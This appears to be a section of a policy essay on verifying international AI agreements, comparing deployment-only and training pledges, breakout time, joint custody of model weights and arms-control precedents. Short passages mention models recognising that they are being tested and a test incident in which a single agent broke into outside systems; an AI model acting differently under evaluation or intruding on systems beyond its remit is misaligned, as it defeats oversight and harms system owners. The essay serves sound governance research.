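Even a one-word result can reveal something sensitive. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learns of a weakness in the other side's defences. The developer will want to inspect the questions before agreeing to them, but seeing them would let it prepare the model. Assessors from a neutral country could read both sides' material and approve the test. Even if the questions are secret, a model could still recognise that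 it is being tested, so passing a test in an enclave should be treated as cautiously as passing one elsewhere.

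## Whether training can be left out

A developer that promises not to deploy a model, but keeps the right to train it, can finish the model, store it, and break the promise at any time. If it had also promised not to train the model, it would first have to spend weeks or months training it, which would give inspectors time to catch the breach. This argument for extending a pledge to training holds even if inspectors can detect every deployment, because they may detect it too late.

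Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time between a decision to break a pledge and the moment the forbidden system is in effective use. The argument has three premises:

- A developer can put a trained model to use far faster than it can train a new one.
- Detecting the breach and responding to it takes longer than that.
- The developer gains a great deal before anyone responds.

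If all three are true, a deployment-only pledge gives the other parties too little warning.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A ten-gigabit-per-second link can copy them to another building in about 13 minutes. Training takes far longer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. Assume this model took three months to train and inspectors visit once a month.

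If the pledge forbids training, inspectors have three chances to catch a violation during the training run. If each inspection has a 60% chance of detecting the run, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6%. If the pledge forbids only use, the same run doesn't violate it. Once the developer decides to break the pledge, the model could be in use within an hour, but the next inspection is 15 days away on average.

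### How fast a developer can start using a model

The developer may not even need the 13 minutes, because the weights are already in the building where training ended. It does need chips, but a deployment-only pledge lets it keep all the chips it trains with. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, the 100,000 that trained GPT-6 Astra could run 12,500 copies. The developer would have to stop training on any chips it used this way, which is expensive, but serving a small group of users would take only a few hundred.

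The premise is weaker for someone who has the weights but not many chips, such as a thief. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Someone with the weights but no data centre could run a few copies almost at once but would need months to build enough capacity to serve a whole economy. But some harmful uses don't need that scale. In Anthropic's test incidents, a single agent broke into outside systems.

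The comparison also assumes that training is slow, which depends on how many chips the developer has. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. A cluster of 100,000 would take 29 days and could finish between two monthly inspections. The largest models need more computation, and fine-tuning an existing model needs much less. A limit on training therefore guarantees months of warning only if it is low enough given how many chips the developer owns.

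For this reason, *AI breakout time*, an essay published on LessWrong in September 2026, proposes setting the limit in units of time. An authority would choose the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years (the breakout time) to get from there to a gravely dangerous level. It could trade chips against capability. For example, a weaker model and twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger model and half as many. If someone published a more efficient training method, the authority would lower the permitted level.

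According to the essay, the margin needs to be this wide because progress speeds up as AI gets better at AI research, which makes forecasts unreliable. If the estimate is three years, the actual time might be one year, which would still give governments time to act, but an estimate of one year might mean only four months. A deployment-only pledge would let a developer train a model to the dangerous level, which by this measure would leave no breakout time.

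### How fast anyone could respond

Inspections are assumed to be monthly, but continuous monitoring with network taps might expose secret use within a day. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that with near-real-time verification, a violator would have to finish its decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

But responding to a detected violation takes time, because the alarm may be false and has to be checked, and governments then have to agree on what to do. The quickest response would be automatic. Harack and colleagues describe chips that run at full capacity only while they hold a valid licence, so the issuer can stop a violator by not renewing its licences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that, under such schemes, a state that had secretly prepared a way around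 the locks could start at once, while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own chips.

A state can also break out openly by withdrawing from the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses a notice period of four months, which would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers examined. Under a deployment-only pledge, a state could spend those four months training and testing a model, then use it as soon as it left. A limit on training would give its rivals longer to respond, because they would have the four months plus the time the state needed to train.

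Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how much monitoring a rivalry needs when the time to respond is short. Two countries have paused AI development, and either can secretly resume. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that nobody answers in time is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because then

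0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a continuing violation, and w the response window in months, meaning the time in which a discovery can still be answered. The chance of timely detection is then

1 − e^(−mw)

With a window of 12 months, m only has to be 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. The required rate is inversely proportional to the window, so a one-month window would require 0.38. Gan assumes that monitoring costs rise with the rate. In the example, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056, so the agreement is worth joining if the window is at least seven months, but not if it is one month.

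Gan's payoffs and costs are illustrative, and the model concerns secret development, so these figures don't prove that a ban on use would fail. But the inverse relation applies more generally. If secret use gives a violator what it wants in a twelfth of the time that secret training would, discoveries must be twelve times as frequent to deter it. Deterrence is also a modest standard, since a 32% chance of detection leaves a violator a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

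In the same model, a ban on training loses its advantage if the parties keep buying chips. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind needs 12 months of secret work to catch up. After one year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because its computing power has grown. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

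### How much a breach would gain

The third premise is true of some uses and false of others. A developer that breaks a release pledge by selling the model earns money until someone notices, which will not take long, and it can then withdraw the product. But if the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

A developer that secretly uses a withheld model for AI research gains an advantage gradually. If the model doubles the speed of its research and inspectors discover this after a month, the developer has gained about one extra month of progress. Its rivals can probably tolerate that, unless each improvement makes the next one so much faster that the lead keeps growing. A cyberattack, by contrast, may be over within a day and do permanent damage.

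Gan's own figures show that whether cheating brings a decisive gain depends on what counts as decisive. A follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes its paused rival after a year. But the rival has better technology, and after restarting on schedule it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is worth having only if the follower can use it before then.

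War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies similar reasoning to whether states would accept monitoring at all. An agreement that only provides warning is attractive when neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead in frontier AI is decisive, the leading state has little reason to provide warning, though the state behind may welcome it.

The breakout argument is persuasive when the trained model is much stronger than anything else available and can do irreversible harm in hours or days. It is weak for ordinary commercial releases and only moderately strong for secret research. A limit on future training also can't lengthen the breakout time of a model that already exists.

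### What monitoring of training would add

Monitoring training gives earlier warning of new models, even without limits on training. War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China could each train as much as they liked, but would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation in advance and let the other monitor it. A government that saw an unusually large run begin would have weeks or months to ask questions or prepare, instead of first hearing of the model when someone used it.

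An inspection triggered by deployment can also cover training, as China's domestic rules allow. According to Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, but regulators may then examine the model's training data and algorithms. A deployment-only pledge could work the same way. But a developer that never offered its model to the public would never trigger an inspection. Zhao contrasts the Chinese rules with Amodei's proposal, which would give evaluators continuing access during training.

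Shavit proposed the first detailed method for monitoring training runs, and most later plans resemble it. It has three parts:

1. Built-in software on each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and checkpoints of the weights along the way.
3. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

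Inspectors then choose chips at random. For each saved copy of the weights, the developer must produce a transcript of the training that led to it. The two sides repeat a short section of that training on trusted machines and check whether they get the same weights. The inspectors work with short codes computed from the weights and data, so the developer can keep both secret.

Random inspection works well for finding a large training run because the run uses so many chips. If a forbidden run uses 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, inspecting 44 of them gives a 99% chance of picking at least one that took part. If only 100 chips are secretly answering questions, inspectors need to check about 4,500 for the same chance. Shavit's saved copies of the weights might also help find these chips, because the weights stay the same from one copy to the next on a machine that only serves a finished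 model but keep changing on one that takes part in reinforcement learning. Comparing copies would expose some false claims about training, but not an engineer who secretly sends questions to a machine in a real training run.

Harack and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025. They separate a training plan, which lists the data, algorithm and settings before a run starts, from the transcript, which records what happened. A proof of training is evidence that the training recorded in the transcript produced a particular model. A verifier can check the plan before the run, test the model while it is still learning, or examine everything after the run. Checking beforehand gives the most warning, and the parties could lock the chips until the plan passes. Checking afterwards allows more thorough tests, but the developer could finish a forbidden run before anyone caught it. Developers may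 still prefer the later check, because a delay makes their secrets less valuable to a spy.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version of its report on verification, likewise combines activity logs with reruns of a sample. Some monitoring could begin without new equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide.

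Training records would also show whether a released model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, was derived from a withheld one. The parties could require a proof of training for every model in use, so that using a model with no recorded history would itself be a violation. This may be the most useful thing training records could add to a deployment-only pledge, and it requires no limit on training.

### What training records would miss

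As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fall below any fixed compute threshold, and the verifier may have no record of their training. Shavit acknowledges that the method does not cover small-scale training or the fine-tuning of existing models, and that hundreds of thousands of older chips had already been sold without the security features it needs.

A developer could also divide a large training run among many small sites. MIRI warns that monitoring only large data centres gives cheats a reason to do this, and Harack and colleagues assume that it will work with little loss of efficiency. In a separate study of distributed training, MIRI is fairly confident that inspectors could still expose it. The sites have to keep exchanging data, and although the operator can disguise the traffic, inspecting one site may reveal its connections to the rest. This possibility is more reassuring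 for a run spread over dozens of sites than for one that fits in two or three.

A model can also become more capable without new training. Suppose it solves a problem in 5% of attempts and can tell when a solution works. With 60 independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Longer reasoning and better tools can have a similar effect. Training records would not show these gains, because the weights haven't changed. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could limit the computation spent on each answer, but checking such a limit requires monitoring use.

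Verification can also expose secrets. War on the Rocks argues that each additional measure of assurance may reveal something of strategic value, and that better AI analysis increases this risk because the tools used to detect violations can also be used to infer secrets from the same data. A government that hides more to protect itself leaves more doubt about its compliance, and its rival's domestic critics will then demand further inspections.

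Public accounts of the US-China talks mention nothing this intrusive. The Indian Express reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, and that Washington proposed a system for notifying each other of certain AI-related security incidents. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

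### Whether strict control of one stage is enough

If monitoring both training and use is too intrusive, the parties might control a single stage very strictly and leave the others alone. Harack and colleagues conclude that strict control of one stage can be useful because it changes how much the verifier has to check later, but they don't claim that it is always enough.

Controls on use are the most precise. A defender and an attacker may make the same request to find a software flaw, and no rule about training can distinguish them. But Harack and colleagues think use is generally harder to regulate than development. People use models in many places for many purposes, and their requests contain private information. Even a small amount of use can be dangerous, so the verifier has to examine a large share of all use. Checking an answer thoroughly can also take much more computation than producing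 it. Governments are likely to resist such checks on their most sensitive systems, since states have historically been more willing to regulate what they build in peacetime than how they use their weapons.

Strict control of chips could in principle make a deployment-only pledge sufficient. If every capable chip could run only models on an approved list, what the developer had trained would not matter. In practice, the developer also needs those chips to train and test the withheld model, so the chips can't block it entirely. The rule would also have to cover every chip that can run a model. Shavit notes that finished models can run on consumer graphics cards, and that enforcing rules at that level would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considers highly unacceptable.

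Strict control of model creation avoids that problem, because far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than can run one. But a ban on creating a model prevents its beneficial uses as well as its harmful ones, and also prevents researchers from studying it.

The weights are a better point of control. Developers can't use a model without them, and when training ends they may exist in only one place. If the parties can keep them there, the developer can train the model and the other parties don't need to monitor every chip that could run it.

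### Joint custody of the finished weights

Harack and colleagues describe a way for two parties to lock up a model so that neither can use it alone. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains the model on machines that both sides have inspected.
2. Whenever weights leave those machines, the hardware encrypts them with two keys, one from the developer and one from the verifier.
3. The encrypted weights go to a neutral data centre that both sides monitor.
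4. Protected machines there run the agreed checks without showing the weights to anyone.
5. If the model passes, the verifier hands over its key, and the developer unlocks its own copy.

The verifier never sees the weights, and the developer can't copy or run its expensive model until the checks are finished. This gives the developer a strong reason to answer the verifier's questions.

Harack and colleagues designed joint custody for a model that the developer will eventually use. Under a pledge not to deploy a model, the verifier could withhold its key until the pledge ended. A developer that broke off the agreement would have only an encrypted file and would have to train the model again. Joint custody therefore makes the breakout time almost as long for a finished model as for one that hasn't been trained yet.

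| Arrangement | What the developer must do to break out | Rough breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-only pledge, developer holds the weights | Load the model onto chips | Minutes to days |
| Deployment-only pledge, weights in joint custody | Train the model again or defeat the locks | Weeks to months, if the locks hold |
| Ban on training above a threshold | Train the model | Weeks to months, less with more chips |
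| Limit set by breakout time | Get from permitted to dangerous abilities | Two to three years, if the estimate is right |

The main uncertainty is whether the encryption can protect the model. The encryption depends on new security hardware or on confidential computing, which a capable state might defeat. The hardware also has to recognise which data are weights, since encrypting everything would make the machines useless for ordinary work. A developer could try to extract the weights through an unguarded channel, or collect enough of the model's answers to train another model to imitate it.

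The location of the training site also matters, because the chips have to work with the weights during training, and a government that seized a site on its own territory might recover the weights before anyone could stop it. The parties could put the training site in a neutral country too, and give either side the right to wipe the site's memory in an emergency. A further advantage is that a state that left the agreement would lose the chips it had placed there, though this risk would also make governments hesitate to put much of their computing power abroad. Harack and colleagues think construction of such a site could start immediately, but say that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

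### How much of training the verifier must still see

Joint custody doesn't require limits on training. The verifier doesn't have to know what data or algorithm the developer used, how much computation training took, or how well the model performed. These are most of the secrets that a full-scope pledge would put at risk.

The verifier does need to know about the run before it starts, so that it can inspect the machines, confirm that they encrypt outgoing weights, and check every other route by which data could leave. These safeguards must also cover the checkpoints that developers save during training, since a copy from a week before the end may be nearly as good as the finished model. The fingerprint described for release pledges can be deposited after training is over, but custody has to be in place before then because copying leaves no trace.

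The verifier also has to make sure that nobody trained the same model somewhere else. Harack and colleagues note that a complete training plan should be enough to reproduce a model with only small differences, so a developer could run the plan once in the sealed site and again in a secret one. To rule this out, the verifier needs an account of the developer's other chips. But it would be looking for a second large training run, which is much easier to find than a few hundred chips running the model. Small hidden sites matter less when nobody has the weights to run on them. Verification would therefore take less work than under an ordinary ban on use, although this advantage would disappear if the weights leaked even once.

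Testing and further training would have to happen inside the sealed site. To prevent internal use there, the parties would need rules on what may leave the site, like those for a sealed test environment. These rules would slow research, and reinforcement learning that relies on the open internet would be very hard to do there.

A deployment-only pledge can leave training unrestricted, but verifying the pledge still requires some inspection of training. If the finished model is held in joint custody, the verifier can mostly check just where training takes place and what it produces. Without joint custody, the developer can use the model within minutes, so the verifier has to monitor the developer's chips closely enough to respond in time.

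Joint custody comes too late for models that already exist. OpenAI has had the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra since training ended, and locking up one copy would not prove that there are no others. *AI breakout time* suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and some of Anthropic's strongest models to lengthen the breakout time, but inspectors who watched the deletion still couldn't be sure that no copies were hidden. For these models, the verifier would still have to check what the chips are running.

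## What arms control shows about narrow and wide pledges

For at least a century, governments have had to choose between limiting a weapon's use and limiting the work that comes before it. Building and testing a weapon correspond roughly to training and evaluating a model, and fielding or using the weapon corresponds to deployment. The match is loose because a model, unlike a missile, can be copied in 13 minutes. But past treaties are the best evidence on whether rivals can check a narrow promise more easily than a wide one.

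| Agreement | What it forbade | What it left free | How the parties checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Using chemical and biological weapons in war | Making, testing and storing them | No agreed method |
| Partial test ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, production and deployment | Their own instruments |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | Building rockets and satellites | Their own intelligence |
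| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | New nuclear-armed states | Peaceful production of nuclear fuel | International inspectors |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Developing, testing and deploying certain missile defences | Laboratory research | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and storing the weapons | Peaceful and protective research | No standing method |
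| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | Missile launchers above agreed numbers | Launchers within those numbers | Satellites and observation of flight tests |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All land-based intermediate-range missiles | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, storing and using the weapons | Peaceful chemistry | Inspections |

### Bans on the visible part of an activity

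The Geneva Protocol is the closest precedent for a deployment-only pledge. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, points out that the protocol restricted only the most observable use of chemical and biological weapons. A gas attack on a battlefield has many witnesses, so the parties could manage without inspectors, but they discovered violations only after an attack. United Nations investigators confirmed in the 1980s that Iran's soldiers had suffered gas attacks, but Iraq went on using gas. Many governments had also reserved the right to retaliate in kind and kept stocks ready, so their breakout time was only the time needed to bring shells to the front.

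The 1963 treaty began as an attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven, according to the War on the Rocks essay. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

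The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't limit the rockets that could put them there. It has no verification clause. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1966 American report's conclusion that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to conceal bombs in orbit. American officials decided that their own intelligence was enough to monitor compliance.

All three agreements restricted something that outsiders could see, as would a promise not to sell a model to the public. A pledge not to use a model internally restricts something outsiders can't see, as if the negotiators of 1963 had banned only underground tests. An AI agreement modelled on the 1963 compromise would probably cover public release and the largest training runs, which occupy whole data centres for weeks, but not internal use.

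### Tests that made deployment countable

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. SALT II, the second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, therefore relied on flight tests. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted towards the ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles, even if most of them carried only one.

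The rule worked because flight tests are hard to hide. The missile crosses open sky and radios back measurements, which the other side can record. SALT II also forbade encrypting those signals where encryption would impede verification. The parties would have had great difficulty checking the treaty's limit on deployment without information about testing.

The ABM Treaty went further by banning the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied only once a prototype reached field testing, partly because neither side could observe earlier laboratory work with its own intelligence. The treaty also forbade testing ordinary air-defence missiles against strategic missiles, which made it harder to pass off a forbidden system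 as an air defence. Even so, the Reagan administration argued in 1985 that the treaty permitted tests of defences based on new physical principles, and the two governments disputed the point for years.

SALT II's counting rule could apply to AI. If a model had shown a dangerous ability in any test, every copy and every slightly modified version would count as dangerous, whatever filters the developer had added. The verifier would no longer have to determine what each deployed version could do.

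Two differences make this precedent less useful for AI. AI evaluations happen indoors on ordinary chips, so outsiders cannot observe them without the developer's help. The incentives to test also differ. A state that avoids flight tests gives up something valuable, because its generals will not rely on a missile that has never flown. A developer can use a model without ever testing it for dangerous abilities, so a rule that counted only demonstrated abilities would reward developers for not testing. Training is a better counterpart to the flight test, because nobody can have the model without it. A compute threshold already works somewhat like the SALT II rule, by treating every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute as potentially dangerous.

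### Wide bans, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention covers nearly every stage before use, yet it has no standing verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for nearly two decades. A wide pledge gives inspectors more violations to look for, but it still needs a system of inspections.

Harack and colleagues attribute the omission partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. They cite a remark attributed to President Nixon that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The technology was another reason. Mark Daley notes in his War on the Rocks essay that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Later negotiations on inspections broke down over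 commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

Chemical weapons were more useful in war, and governments would not accept a full ban until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Vaynman and Volpe add that chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. It is therefore good evidence that states can verify a wide ban, but also that a wide ban may take much longer to negotiate than a narrow one.

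The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most instructive precedent for AI, because it permits the stage before weapons but opens it to inspection. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They could still produce enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials at the core of a bomb, if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that the purpose was peaceful. A pledge that restricted only deployment, and left training unlimited but open to inspection, would have much the same structure. A senior American official argued in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant but rarely establish what went on inside it, and the same is true of a data centre.

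Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the IAEA checks whether three sources of information agree: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and what analysts find in open sources and other records. One of the 24 tools in the study is an itemised list of all nuclear material at a site, with its type, quantity and location, which the agency uses to calculate whether anything is missing. For AI, Krawec's equivalent is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. This seems sound for chips, although Krawec rates its feasibility as low until some central body has the power to demand such lists. It wouldn't work for weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place and so doesn't create the gap in the inventory that stolen plutonium would.

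### Why access that reassures also exposes

States seldom accept inspections, even though inspections might solve the problem of trust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is the information that inspections reveal. An agreement must make one side's conduct transparent enough to reassure the other, without revealing so much that attacking or out-arming the first side becomes attractive.

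Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds before anyone reacts, and τ the chance that the watcher detects a round that hasn't yet succeeded. Let S be the value of what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be what the cheater gains if it succeeds, and k what a round of arming costs. If we ignore the discount that the model applies to later gains, an agreement without inspections is possible when

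[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, which makes the right side 0.8. If satellites and spies provide a 20% chance of detection, the left side is 0.56 and the agreement fails. If inspectors raised that chance to 40% and learned nothing else, the left side would be 0.92 and the agreement would hold.

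The second requirement applies because inspectors usually do learn something else. If the watcher needs a 40% chance of detecting a violation to be reassured, but any inspection with more than a 30% chance would show it how to win a war, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear weapons inspections, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials read his obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded his life, so inspectors could not rule out secret weapons without learning things that would help an attacker get to him.

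An AI cluster could create the same difficulty. If it runs both a commercial service and an intelligence agency's analysis, records showing that nobody used a forbidden model may also reveal what the agency was investigating. The privacy-preserving checks proposed for internal use are meant to separate these two kinds of information.

The INF Treaty is a successful example of such separation in arms control. Early in the negotiations, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and industrial processes. The two sides eventually agreed on access to a single production site. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the forbidden type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations,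 but both governments considered the remaining risk acceptable.

Verifying a broader pledge can expose less than verifying a narrower one. Coe and Vaynman give an example in a footnote about the years between the world wars, when governments could not agree on limits for land and air forces, partly because civilian vehicles and aircraft were so easy to convert to military use. If the powers had banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, nobody would have had to distinguish an army truck from a farmer's. Spies might then have been able to check compliance without inspections, but every country would have had to give up its trucks.

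The best argument from arms control for widening an AI pledge is that a total ban is easier to verify. If an agreement banned all large-scale AI computing, a busy data centre would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what its chips were doing. Such a ban would also give up nearly everything AI is useful for. A full-scope pledge that still permitted some training and some use would get much less of this benefit, because inspectors would again have to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

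### Whether outsiders can tell the uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people build and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and each inspection exposes more if the technology is also highly integrated.

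The study covers 24 technologies and 29 historical episodes. Agreement was easiest where a technology was distinctive and had few uses, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s. Nuclear technology is hard to classify as peaceful or military, but it is separate from the rest of the economy, so states could tolerate intrusive inspection. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but raised no security concern beyond the civil nuclear programme. Warships are integrated with much else but easy to recognise, so states could verify the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 using only spies and newspapers. Agreement is hardest where a technology is in use everywhere and its military and peaceful uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone and put cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology in it.

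A technology can also move into the dead zone. By the early 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration gave both reasons: other space systems could serve as weapons, and inspections that might settle whether they were weapons would disclose too much.

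The sorting by technology is persuasive but open to dispute. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 with SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles also became easier to identify, because military ones moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, but the second is more useful for AI because it suggests that states could make an activity easier to verify by changing how they carry it out. For example, they could keep unlisted models in a few designated clusters, much as military missiles were kept in silos.

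By these two measures, a very large training run is fairly distinctive, because few other activities need so many chips working together for so long. Internal use of a finished model is much closer to the dead zone, because it looks like evaluation and customer service and runs throughout a developer's work. Daley places large-scale AI computing somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, since the buildings are visible but a single cluster may serve commercial, scientific and military users.

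### What counts as adequate verification

Seismology could not determine whether three inspections were enough or seven were needed. Daley draws here on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification treats whether verification is "adequate" as a political judgement. Instruments have measurable detection limits and false-alarm rates, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

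Opponents of a treaty can exploit that risk. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents emphasised the assumptions that most favoured the cheater, while supporters emphasised how difficult the operation would be.

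*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper on military AI systems, quotes a more practical standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze. He considered verification effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. By that standard, a few hundred chips unaccounted for might be acceptable under a limit on large training runs but not under a ban on use.

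Daley expects the same arguments over AI. Negotiators would have to decide what size of undeclared training run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon, and how to add up the parts of a run split across several sites. Some objections would identify real faults, and others would come from people who opposed any agreement and presented their opposition as technical concerns.

His essay makes a strong case that a wider scope can cause the whole agreement to fail. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and records of how heavily the machines were used. This information would also reveal how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power and which sites did national-security work. Even reports that state only whether a laboratory complied could, over time, reveal the timing of its experiments, and a rival could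 store them to analyse later with better AI. Adding evaluations would expose still more, because the list of abilities a government tests for shows what it hopes to build or fears that others have. Each addition gives another ministry or company a reason to object.

This argument supports a limited scope, but not necessarily one limited to deployment. In Daley's own example, the two governments declare and monitor large training runs, but the arrangement does not cover how AI systems are used.

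Coe and Vaynman would put less weight on domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because each government refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks, and governments refuse because those inspections are dangerous. The test-ban talks fit both accounts. Fear of espionage explains why Moscow would not accept unlimited inspections, but it does not easily explain why Moscow could tolerate three a year and not seven. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that upheavals such as a change of leader can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

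Daley suggests settling some technical questions before governments commit to positions. Engineers from both sides would test what a monitoring system can detect and what information it leaks, using threats agreed in advance. An independent group would then repeat the tests. An international group of scientists did similar work for two decades before governments adopted a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so he proposes short cycles of testing that unofficial groups could begin.

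### Weapons and nuclear command

Some deployment pledges concern a purpose rather than a particular model. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. A state could keep a pledge not to deploy such weapons while training any model it liked. An outsider would have to know what the software inside a weapon can do to check that the state was keeping the pledge.

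Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only part of the weapon's software, which would keep most of the design secret. Engineers would divide the software into verification zones, which inspectors may read, and quarantine zones, which stay secret. Inspectors would assume that the quarantine zones contain AI. The part that fires the weapon would be in a verification zone, and inspectors would trace the commands that reach it. If any could come from a quarantine zone, they would have to assume that AI could fire the weapon. Because the owner could change the software after the inspection, Mittelsteadt adds ways to detect tampering, such as checking the software against a code computed at the inspection. Those checks require continued access to the weapon.

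Harack and colleagues consider several other approaches and find a serious weakness in each. A state could show that a drone's processor is too weak for full autonomy, but almost any design detail this revealed could help an enemy defeat the weapon. A drone that can't fire by itself could also take orders by radio from an AI system elsewhere, although jamming would make this unreliable. A state could prove that the drone contained an approved model when it left the factory, but it couldn't update the software without another inspection. Weapons could keep sealed logs of their actions for a neutral party to examine after the war. This might discourage some abuses, but the examination would come too late to stop those that occurred.

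They think five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computation verifiable, but would raise the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". They add that, in current diplomacy, governments mostly apply their own interpretations of the rules to their own weapons, and others see very little of how this is done.

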